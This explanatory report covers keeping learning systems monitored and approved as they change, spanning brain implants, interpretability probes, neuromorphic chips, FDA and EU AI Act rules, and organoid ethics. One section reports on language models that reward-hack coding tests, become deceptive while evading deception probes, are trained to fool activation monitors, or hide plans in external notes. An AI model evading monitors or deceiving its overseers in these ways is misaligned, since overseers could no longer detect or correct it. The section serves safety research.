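Some implants need very little recalibration. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual with ALS without Recalibration for 3 Months*, Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023) placed electrodes on the surface of a participant's brain. Their decoder recognised six spoken commands with a median accuracy of about 91% for three months without retraining. Surface electrodes average over many neurons, which probably helps, and six commands are much easier to tell apart than a whole vocabulary.

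Natraj and colleagues (2025) used surface electrodes to let a paralysed man control a robotic arm for about seven months (*Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days enables long-term neuroprosthetic control*). The activity patterns for different imagined movements kept the same relationships to one another, but the whole set shifted a little from day to day. The researchers fitted a decoder to many days of data so it would work across the range of shifts.

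Electrodes that go into the brain provide more detail but usually need more frequent updates. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decoded the attempted speech of a man with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. On the second day of use, the system got 90.2% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. With further training data, it reached 97.5% and stayed there until more than eight months after surgery. In a 2025 follow-up, Card and colleagues reported that the man had used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with word accuracy above 99% in formal tests.

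*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that needs no separate calibration sessions. The participant wrote by imagining handwriting. A language model corrected likely errors in the decoded text, and the system retrained its decoder on the assumption that the corrected text was what the participant had meant to write. Accuracy averaged 93.8% over 403 days.

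#### What the user supplies

These results show that people can interpret changing neural activity for years. But in nearly every case, somebody knows the right answer. The screen shows the target during a calibration session, and users can see and correct wrong words during free use. Fan and colleagues' system relies on people usually meaning to write sensible sentences.

Alignment methods like Degenhart and colleagues' are a partial exception. They make the correction without using the user's intention, but they still need it to fit the original decoder and to check whether the correction worked. They may also be less durable. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor BCIs* (2023), Wilson and colleagues compared methods on five years of recordings from a human user. Methods that only matched the overall distribution of activity to an earlier one failed over long periods. The approach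 that held up inferred which target the user was aiming for and retrained on that.

An overseer checking whether an AI system is planning to deceive someone can't compare a monitor's reading with the system's real plan, because the system doesn't report that plan. It also may not point out the monitor's mistakes. The overseer can recalibrate the monitor with examples that have known answers, such as true and false statements, or cases in which researchers told the system to lie. This can work for lies told on instruction, but lies that a system tells for its own reasons may produce different internal activity.

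Implant users also want their decoders to work, and practise to improve them. A system under surveillance might learn to do the opposite.

### Probes and features after further training

Researchers usually read a concept from an artificial network with a probe, a small classifier fitted to the network's internal activity. They might fit one to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Another method finds features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal. Probes and features are most useful if they remain valid after further training.

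In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found something very similar to representational drift. They followed the parts of language models responsible for several simple tasks as the models trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text). Different attention heads (components that move information between words) took over particular jobs during training, but the overall method of solving each task stayed the same. An explanation of the method would therefore stay accurate longer than one that names the heads.

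A safety probe can fail without anyone trying to defeat it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. Some models became deceptive but no longer triggered a deception probe, because their internal activity had drifted during training. This happened whether or not the training penalised them for triggering the probe. An operator who assumes a system is honest because the probe hasn't triggered could therefore be wrong, even if the system has no incentive to evade the probe.

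In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for evading monitors of their internal activity. The models readily evaded monitors that evaluated each token separately, but had much less success against monitors that evaluated the whole response.

Operators can distinguish two kinds of probe failure by running the new version of a system on the original labelled examples and fitting a second probe to the results. They should score both probes on examples they didn't use for fitting.

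| Old probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The old reading still holds for examples like these |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | The information is still there, but its location or form has changed |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The information has gone, or a simple probe can no longer read it |

The odour responses that Schoonover and colleagues recorded belong in the second row, where refitting the probe is enough. The cultures that Kim and colleagues studied, whose responses seemed to merge, may belong in the third row, where the operator needs a different way to monitor the system.

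### Comparing two versions of a model

Instead of checking old explanations one at a time, researchers can look directly for what has changed, which they call model diffing. One tool for this is a crosscoder, which describes the activity of two versions with a single list of features:

a₁ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,₁ and a₂ ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two versions' activity on the same text, and fⱼ is how strongly feature j is present. The patterns dⱼ,₁ and dⱼ,₂ represent that feature in the first and second versions. If dⱼ,₁ is close to zero and dⱼ,₂ is large, the feature is probably new. If both are large but point in different directions, the concept is still present but its representation has changed.

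In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small Gemma model before and after chat training. The standard version of the method wrongly labelled many features as new, because its penalty for using too many features could shrink a feature's pattern to zero in one model even when the concept was present there. A different way of limiting the number of active features largely fixed this. The features still labelled as new included several related to refusals and one that responded to false information.

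A simpler comparison can reveal what a model has recently learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues recorded a model's activity on unrelated text before and after training it on a narrow subject, then calculated the difference. When they magnified this difference and added it to the model's activity, the model wrote text that resembled the training material. This worked on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, so learning from varied daily use may not leave such a clear one.

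Model diffing needs both versions to process the same inputs, which is impossible for a neural culture because the earlier version no longer exists. The operator can compare new recordings only with recordings made at the time, so they can't find out the result of a test that nobody thought to run on the earlier culture.

### Traces of learning in a physical response

Some evidence of learning may be available without an earlier version. Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Physical effects of learning*, studied networks that settle into the state with the lowest energy, such as webs of springs or certain electrical circuits. Near that state, the energy of a small disturbance x is:

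E = ½ xᵀ H x

The Hessian, H, describes how stiff the network is in every direction. A push of strength f along a direction with stiffness λ moves the network by f/λ, so a small push has a large effect when stiffness is low.

Learning changes these stiffnesses predictably. A network learns to produce a definite response to a weak input by becoming softer in the directions that matter for the task. Stern and colleagues found that trained networks respond more strongly to random disturbances, that their responses are concentrated in fewer directions, and that the softest directions line up with the task.

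For example, suppose a network has ten independent directions, each with a stiffness of 1, and training lowers the stiffness of one to 0.1. If an investigator then pushes equally hard in every direction, the network moves ten times as far in the softened direction as in any other. That direction now accounts for 92% of the response, measured by squared distance (100 out of 109), up from 10% before training.

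An investigator could therefore disturb an unfamiliar device at random and get some idea of whether it has been trained, and which inputs the training involved, without seeing its weights or data. *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2024) extends this to individual connections. In its simulations, the connections most sensitive to disturbance also tended to matter most for the task.

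The theory covers linear networks with weak inputs. Junctions in a nanowire network switch abruptly and neurons fire in spikes, so the theory describes both only loosely. A direction can also be soft by accident, so the investigator needs an untrained device of the same kind for comparison. With only a few electrodes, the investigator can push and measure in only some directions.

Even a full measurement would show only what a device is sensitive to, not whether its response is harmful. The measurement may be most useful for deciding when to run other tests. If an operator measures the softest directions every week and a new one appears, the device has probably learned something since its last evaluation.

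### Explanations tied to one substrate

Some safety researchers doubt that interpretability can keep up with changing systems at all. The MoSSAIC framework (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities) develops this argument. Its proponents use "substrate" to mean every layer beneath the one a researcher is studying, such as a model's architecture, its software and the chip, rather than the physical material alone.

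Some researchers argue that interpretability research relies on two assumptions: that AI systems will stay similar enough in structure for today's methods to remain useful, and that knowing the structure allows reliable predictions about behaviour. New architectures threaten the first assumption. For example, researchers had to rework tools made for transformers before using them on Mamba, a design that processes text differently. Software added around a model is also a threat, because an agent may keep its plans in external notes, where a probe inside the model can't find them.

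Two experiments count against the second bet. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) found inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its internal activity looked harmless to monitors. In the most extreme cases, the share of harmful outputs a monitor caught fell from 100% to zero. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed layers from a language model and found that later layers made up for much of the loss. If a network can do the same thing in several ways, finding and blocking one of them may not stop the behaviour.

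Implants support part of this argument, because an explanation in terms of particular neurons does fail as those neurons change or the electrodes lose track of them. But Gallego and colleagues' decoders worked for up to two years because they relied on a pattern shared by many neurons. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Safaie and colleagues found that such patterns also matched closely between different monkeys making similar movements, and between different mice. So an explanation can still hold after the substrate changes if it describes the right level.

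The implant evidence covers only favourable conditions. The monkeys kept the same bodies and the same task, and their brains changed gradually. The more worrying MoSSAIC scenarios involve an abrupt change of design, or a system that reorganises itself to escape monitoring. Bailey and colleagues' results are more relevant to the second scenario than the implant evidence is, because implant users do not try to hide their intentions from the device.

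### Dynamics in place of weights

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal expect the usual visual explanations to fail for chips that keep rewriting their weights, because showing what a spiking network attended to could require matching the spikes of millions of neurons at microsecond precision. They suggest that auditors instead study how the network's activity changes over time, and they name four things to examine.

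| What auditors would examine | What it means | What it could help to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Attractor landscape | The patterns of activity that the system settles into, and which starting points lead to each | A new stable state that didn't exist during testing |
| Oscillatory coupling | How rhythms in different parts of the system affect one another | A change in how the parts communicate |
| Spike synchrony | How often neurons fire at the same moment | Runaway or seizure-like activity |
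| Stability margin | How far the system is from the point at which small disturbances grow | A loss of control before it happens |

The paper doesn't test the proposal, but some of it is practical. An operator can estimate a stability margin by giving the system a small push and timing its recovery. If 35% of the disturbance remains after ten steps, each step multiplies it by about 0.9, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. If that factor rises to 0.97 over a few weeks, it is getting close to 1, where disturbances stop fading. This method doesn't require access to weights, so it could work on a neural culture, although the operator would have to average over many pushes because of noise.

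The implant results also support studying activity rather than individual connections, because the decoders work even though no one has a map of the synapses in a user's brain. But these decoders track particular patterns with known meanings, whereas synchrony and stability margins summarise the whole system and can stay the same while the meaning of the activity changes.

Over 32 days, Schoonover and colleagues saw little change in how many neurons in mice responded to an odour or in how selective the neurons were. Driscoll and colleagues, also studying mice, found that the overall statistics of activity stayed much the same from day to day. An auditor who watched only those summaries would have reported a stable system, even though the accuracy of a fixed odour classifier fell almost to chance.

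Dynamical measures therefore suit some failures much better than others. A falling stability margin could be a useful warning that a robot's controller is about to oscillate, as the adaptive controllers on the X-15 and F-15 did. But a fraud detector could begin refusing a different group of customers without any change in its stability margin, rhythms or synchrony. To notice that, the operator would have to keep checking the detector's internal patterns and decisions against a set of payments already known to be honest or fraudulent.

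## Approving a system that will change after approval

An operator can keep checking a system as it changes, but many systems also need a regulator's approval before anyone may sell them. Approval usually covers one version of a product. For a system that learns in use, a regulator can instead approve a process of change. The manufacturer states in advance what may change and by how much, which tests each change must pass, and what happens if a change fails them. The approval then covers every version the process can produce.

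Civil aviation authorities have mostly kept to models that developers freeze before approval. Medical device regulators have gone further.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for sale. If a company later makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. A company that retrained its AI model every month could have to apply twelve times a year. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Changes that follow the plan don't need another application.

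Plans are optional, and FDA's advice on writing them isn't binding. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states how often the change will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient.
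- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials said the protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, with pass marks the company sets in advance. They also recommended a table linking every planned change to its tests.

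The company runs these tests itself and records the results, and FDA advises it to tell users what has changed. When the company next applies for something, FDA doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. This saves a great deal of work, but safety then depends on a good plan and on the company following it honestly. If the company makes a change outside the plan or skips part of the protocol, it will probably need a new application.

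The webinar gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during a procedure. Its plan lets the company make detection faster, as long as the system's sensitivity and specificity (how well it finds lesions and avoids false alarms) stay above set levels. The company retrains the system, finds that it is 20% faster and equally accurate, and releases the update without applying again. But to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the company has to apply again, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

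Many US devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the company must compare its new device with that device as FDA cleared it, before any changes made under the plan. Without this rule, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. A changed version can be used for comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a later application.

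The guidance covers continuous learning, in which software changes the model without a person approving each change. FDA says it "will consider" such plans and suggests that companies set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. It's unclear whether the agency has yet authorised a device that learns continuously in use. When FDA first proposed these plans in a 2019 discussion paper, it described the AI devices it had authorised until then as typically "locked". Readers can check a particular device's public summary, where FDA recommends describing the planned changes.

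FDA, Health Canada, and MHRA (the UK's medicines and devices regulator) have jointly published five guiding principles for change control plans.

### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a chest patch that monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The patch uses a digital neuromorphic chip. A network with fixed weights turns each 30-second recording into 64 features, each between 0 and 1. A linear readout combines the features into a score, and the patch alerts a clinic if the score is above 5.

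Some patients have harmless extra heartbeats that score about 5.3, so they get repeated false alarms. The company wants the readout to learn each patient's normal rhythm. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The 64 readout weights may change once a month. No weight may ever be more than 0.01 from its approved value. |
| What stays fixed | The network that produces the features, the alarm threshold and the medical purpose |
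| Training data | Only recordings that a technician has labelled, never the patch's own guesses |
| Test before each update | On the patient's labelled recordings, the new weights must give fewer false alarms and catch every episode that the approved weights catch. |
| Release | The patch keeps a copy of the approved weights, and the clinic receives a note of the change. |

The limit on the weights lets testers check every permitted version at once. Learning can change a recording's score by at most 64 × 0.01, or 0.64. Any recording that scores above 5.64 with the approved weights will therefore set off the alarm in every version the plan allows.

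Before applying, the company tests the approved weights on recordings of atrial fibrillation from 1,000 different patients. Suppose 981 score above 5, and 966 of those score above 5.64. No permitted version can miss more than 34 of the 1,000. If at least 962 recordings score above 5.64, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is above 95% for all permitted versions. It can do the same for false alarms by counting the normal recordings that score below 4.36.

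Testing each new version separately would give a weaker guarantee. A test at 95% confidence passes a version just below the standard about one time in 20. If the patch tried such a version every night, about 18 would pass each year.

The tight limit also restricts how much learning can reduce false alarms. Learning can bring a score of 5.3 below the alarm threshold, but it can't help a patient whose harmless heartbeats score 6. The company could ask for a wider limit, but fewer of the 1,000 recordings would then be certain to set off the alarm.

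The plan also needs stopping rules:

- If a weight reaches its limit, learning stops and the last accepted weights stay in use.
- If two updates in a row fail their test, learning stops until an engineer finds out why.
- If the patch misses an episode that the approved weights would have caught, it reloads them and the company investigates.
- If more than 2% of all patches trigger the second or third rule in one month, the company stops learning in every patch.

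In each case, the patch keeps monitoring the patient. The guarantee covers only changes in the readout, so the company also needs to check the electrodes, which could wear out and distort the features. Counting the changed weights would add little, because an ordinary update may alter all 64.

This plan works because engineers can read, limit and restore the weights of a digital chip. In phase-change memory, the weights could drift past the 0.01 limit without any learning, so the company would have to correct for drift and test aged chips as well as new ones. With a neural culture, nobody can set a limit on the synapses or test a change before it takes effect. The FDA wants modifications to be specific and verifiable, and a culture's changes are neither. A regulator might instead license the procedure that produces the cultures, based on tests that cover a culture's whole life.

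### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar arrangement. It sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 defines mainly by their use. The heart monitor would be high-risk if EU medical device law required an independent body to assess it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

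Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, point 2(f), the documentation must describe in detail these changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

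The heart monitor's plan would fit this exception well. But a neural culture's provider could hardly describe in detail the changes that would keep its accuracy within a certain range, even if the provider could promise that range. The Act still doesn't exclude living hardware. The European Commission, in its February 2025 guidelines, counts biological systems as "machine-based" if they provide computational capacity.

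Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the clinic labels only the recordings that set off the heart monitor's alarm. The patch would learn from its false alarms but never from the episodes it missed, so it would tend to raise fewer and fewer alarms. To prevent this, the patch could also send the clinic 20 randomly chosen silent recordings a month. If 1% of silent recordings contained a missed episode, the clinic would have an 18% chance of finding at least one in a month and a 91% chance in a year.

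Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lives, including events that could help identify a substantial modification. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a patch that a patient wears for years, because the company could delete the log of the first changes before anyone noticed their effects. A record of all 64 weights takes about 128 bytes, so the company could easily keep every version.

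Under Article 14, people overseeing the system must be able to override its output and stop it in a safe state. The heart monitor can't detect anything when it is off, so its safe state is usually to keep running on the approved weights with learning switched off. An operator can disconnect a neural culture from its task, but the cells will keep changing.

Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk requirements apply to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, and to products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. A further proposal that December would remove medical devices from the group to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. Manufacturers therefore need to check the latest consolidated text before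 relying on these dates.

### Three gaps, checked against the law

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that neuromorphic hardware escapes regulation because it makes compute thresholds meaningless, has no fixed weights to inspect, and learns from data that nobody has declared. The Act's text supports some of this argument, but less than they suggest.

#### Compute thresholds

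Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Act counts the total used in training, though Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal describe the unit as operations per second, which would measure a chip's speed.

They are right that spikes don't convert neatly into floating-point operations, but the threshold matters little for the devices they worry about. A chip with a million synapses, each updated 100 times a second for five years, would make about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ updates, roughly one 600-millionth of the threshold. If that chip controlled a medical device or screened job applicants, the system could still be high-risk because of its use. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

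Their main evidence of a mismatch comes from IBM's NorthPole chip. They report that, running a trained language model with three billion parameters, it produced about 73 times as many words or word fragments per unit of energy as an Nvidia H100. NorthPole only does inference, so the result isn't evidence about on-chip learning. It doesn't show a way round the threshold either, because the threshold is based on the computation used to train the model, whichever chip later runs it. The comparison also favours NorthPole, which processed requests in batches of 28 while the H100 handled one at a time. GPUs are usually much more efficient with larger batches.

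Learning in use exposes a weakness in compute thresholds, whatever the hardware. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that measures of a model's capability at training time become less reliable if the model gains abilities afterwards. Recital 111 of the Act describes the compute count as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so later learning appears to fall outside it.

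Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal suggest that regulators require chip makers to publish the energy used for each output. These figures would help buyers compare chips, but they're a poor guide to risk, because a fraud detector that refuses honest customers does the same harm however much energy it uses.

#### Inspectable weights

The second gap depends on the substrate. Article 11 and Annex IV require documentation of a system's general logic, main design choices and any planned changes, but they don't require its weights to stay the same. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal cite Article 13 as requiring documentation of a system's architecture and internal logic, but that article is mainly about instructions for the organisations that use the system.

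Annex VII lets an independent assessor ask for access to a trained model's parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking the model have proved insufficient. The maker of a Loihi 2 system could provide them, but the maker of a neural culture couldn't, so an assessor who had tried the other methods would have no way left to check it. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal conclude that audit and certification "become obsolete", which is too strong for digital chips but a fair warning about living tissue and nanowire networks.

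Their most useful recommendation is to classify hardware by how easy it is to govern, for example by whether its weights are static, keep learning or exist only as analogue states. A regulator could then accept a plan like the heart monitor's for a digital chip but require whole-life testing for a cell culture.

#### Declared datasets

The third gap is the most serious. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", without specifying when the fitting happens. By that definition, a patient's recordings become training data when the patch learns from them. But Article 10 concerns the datasets that providers use to develop a system, and nobody can check in advance whether next year's data will be representative.

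The provider can control what the system learns from, as the heart monitor's company does by accepting only labelled recordings. A household robot that learns from whatever it sees and hears is much harder to control, and visitors may not know that they are supplying its training data. EU data protection law still applies to personal data, but an auditor would struggle to trace a bias to its source.

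#### Laws that no longer apply

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal list three examples of binding law, but only the EU Act is now binding. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law because the bill that contained it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

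### Who is liable for what a system learns

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, gives an example in which three parties shape one system. A developer builds a model and takes effective steps to prevent racial discrimination. A software company retrains it for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

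The agent caused the change, but probably had no way to foresee or detect it. The developer understands the model best, but released one that didn't discriminate. The software company chose to adapt it for an industry with well-known legal risks. Wilf-Townsend doesn't say which of them should pay. The big laboratories are an obvious target for regulation because they currently have both the expertise and the control. The underlying problem is that learning in use gives some of that control to people with much less expertise.

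Responsibility is easier to assign when a user deliberately teaches a system to break the law, though that user may be hard to find or unable to pay. It is unclear how much responsibility the developer should bear for making the system so easy to change.

Regulators could monitor each user's version, but that would threaten privacy. They could instead regulate how developers allow their systems to change. The second option seems better for hardware with a change control plan, because the plan helps to divide responsibility. If the heart monitor misses an episode after a change within its limits, the company should be responsible because it set those limits. If a clinic disables the limits, much of the responsibility should move to the clinic.

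EU law partly addresses this. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. It's debatable whether an insurance agent "makes" a modification just by using the product normally. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. This would help a patient injured by a heart monitor that had learned badly, but not the insurance clients, because discrimination alone isn't a kind of damage the directive covers.

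### Approving devices made of living neurons

A device that computes with human neurons also raises questions for an approver about the cell donors and the tissue itself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (May 2026) found that no UK law or regulator covers the creation and use of neural organoids. The Human Tissue Act 2004 excludes material created outside the body, so its protection ends when a laboratory turns donated cells into a cell line. The Council considers new legislation premature and recommends shared guidance and a record of every organoid project.

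The lack of oversight is more noticeable in computing because much of the work happens in companies, which may have no established ethics review. The Council notes that FinalSpark's customers don't have to disclose what they plan to do with the organoids. The Council's recommendations focus on three-dimensional tissue, so guidance based on them could omit the flat cultures in a CL1 unless someone deliberately includes them.

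#### What donors agreed to

Donors usually give broad consent to future research. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, published in September 2026, reports that some donors might object to computing in particular, for religious reasons or out of concern for the dignity of human neural tissue. The scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates at the meeting didn't agree on how specific consent should be. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms cover commercial use and mention organoids wherever a laboratory can realistically foresee using them.

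Donors can withdraw consent in principle, but often can't in practice once a laboratory has made a cell line from their cells. Ending one culture wouldn't satisfy a donor who objected to their cells being used for computing, because the company could grow another from the same line. An approver should therefore ask for evidence that the original consent covers commercial computing, or that the company has asked the donor again.

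#### Whether the tissue could feel anything

Both reports describe present organoids as unlikely to be sentient, in the ordinary sense of being able to feel. One reason, according to the 2025 Asilomar Conference report, is that organoids lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that many researchers think mammals need for consciousness. Unless transplanted into an animal, they also have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no body to regulate.

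Devices such as the CL1 weaken one part of this argument because they give neurons a simple form of input and output. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics lists connection to a computer that allows interaction with an environment among the factors that could make sentience more likely. Size may matter too. The largest organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, and scientists increasingly regard bees as possibly sentient. A CL1 culture of 200,000 neurons is much smaller and lacks an organoid's structure, but nobody knows where any threshold for sentience would be.

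Participants at Asilomar proposed deciding in advance what combination of size, complexity and function would trigger an ethical review. China's 2025 guidelines on organoid research already call for monitoring neural activity for signs of consciousness but set no numerical limits.

#### Resetting or ending a culture

The Asilomar report asks how to think about "creating and destroying neural tissue specifically for computational purposes" but does not answer. If today's neural cultures feel nothing, an operator can retire a dangerous one without harming it, and the remaining objections concern donors and the loss of evidence.

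The decision would be harder for a culture that had passed a review trigger. Disconnecting it from its task would remove the danger immediately, so the operator could wait for an ethical review before ending its life. But nobody knows whether months without stimulation would be better for it than death. Resetting it could be worse than either, because retraining needs more stimulation, and DishBrain's method relied on pulses the cells were supposed to avoid. Replacing cultures early to limit drift would also mean creating and ending more of them.

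Before the first culture goes into service, a plan for a living device should state what triggers a review, who carries it out, which kinds of stimulation the operator may use for retraining, and who has the authority to end a culture. An operator who leaves these decisions until something goes wrong will have to make them while customers are waiting and the tissue is still changing.
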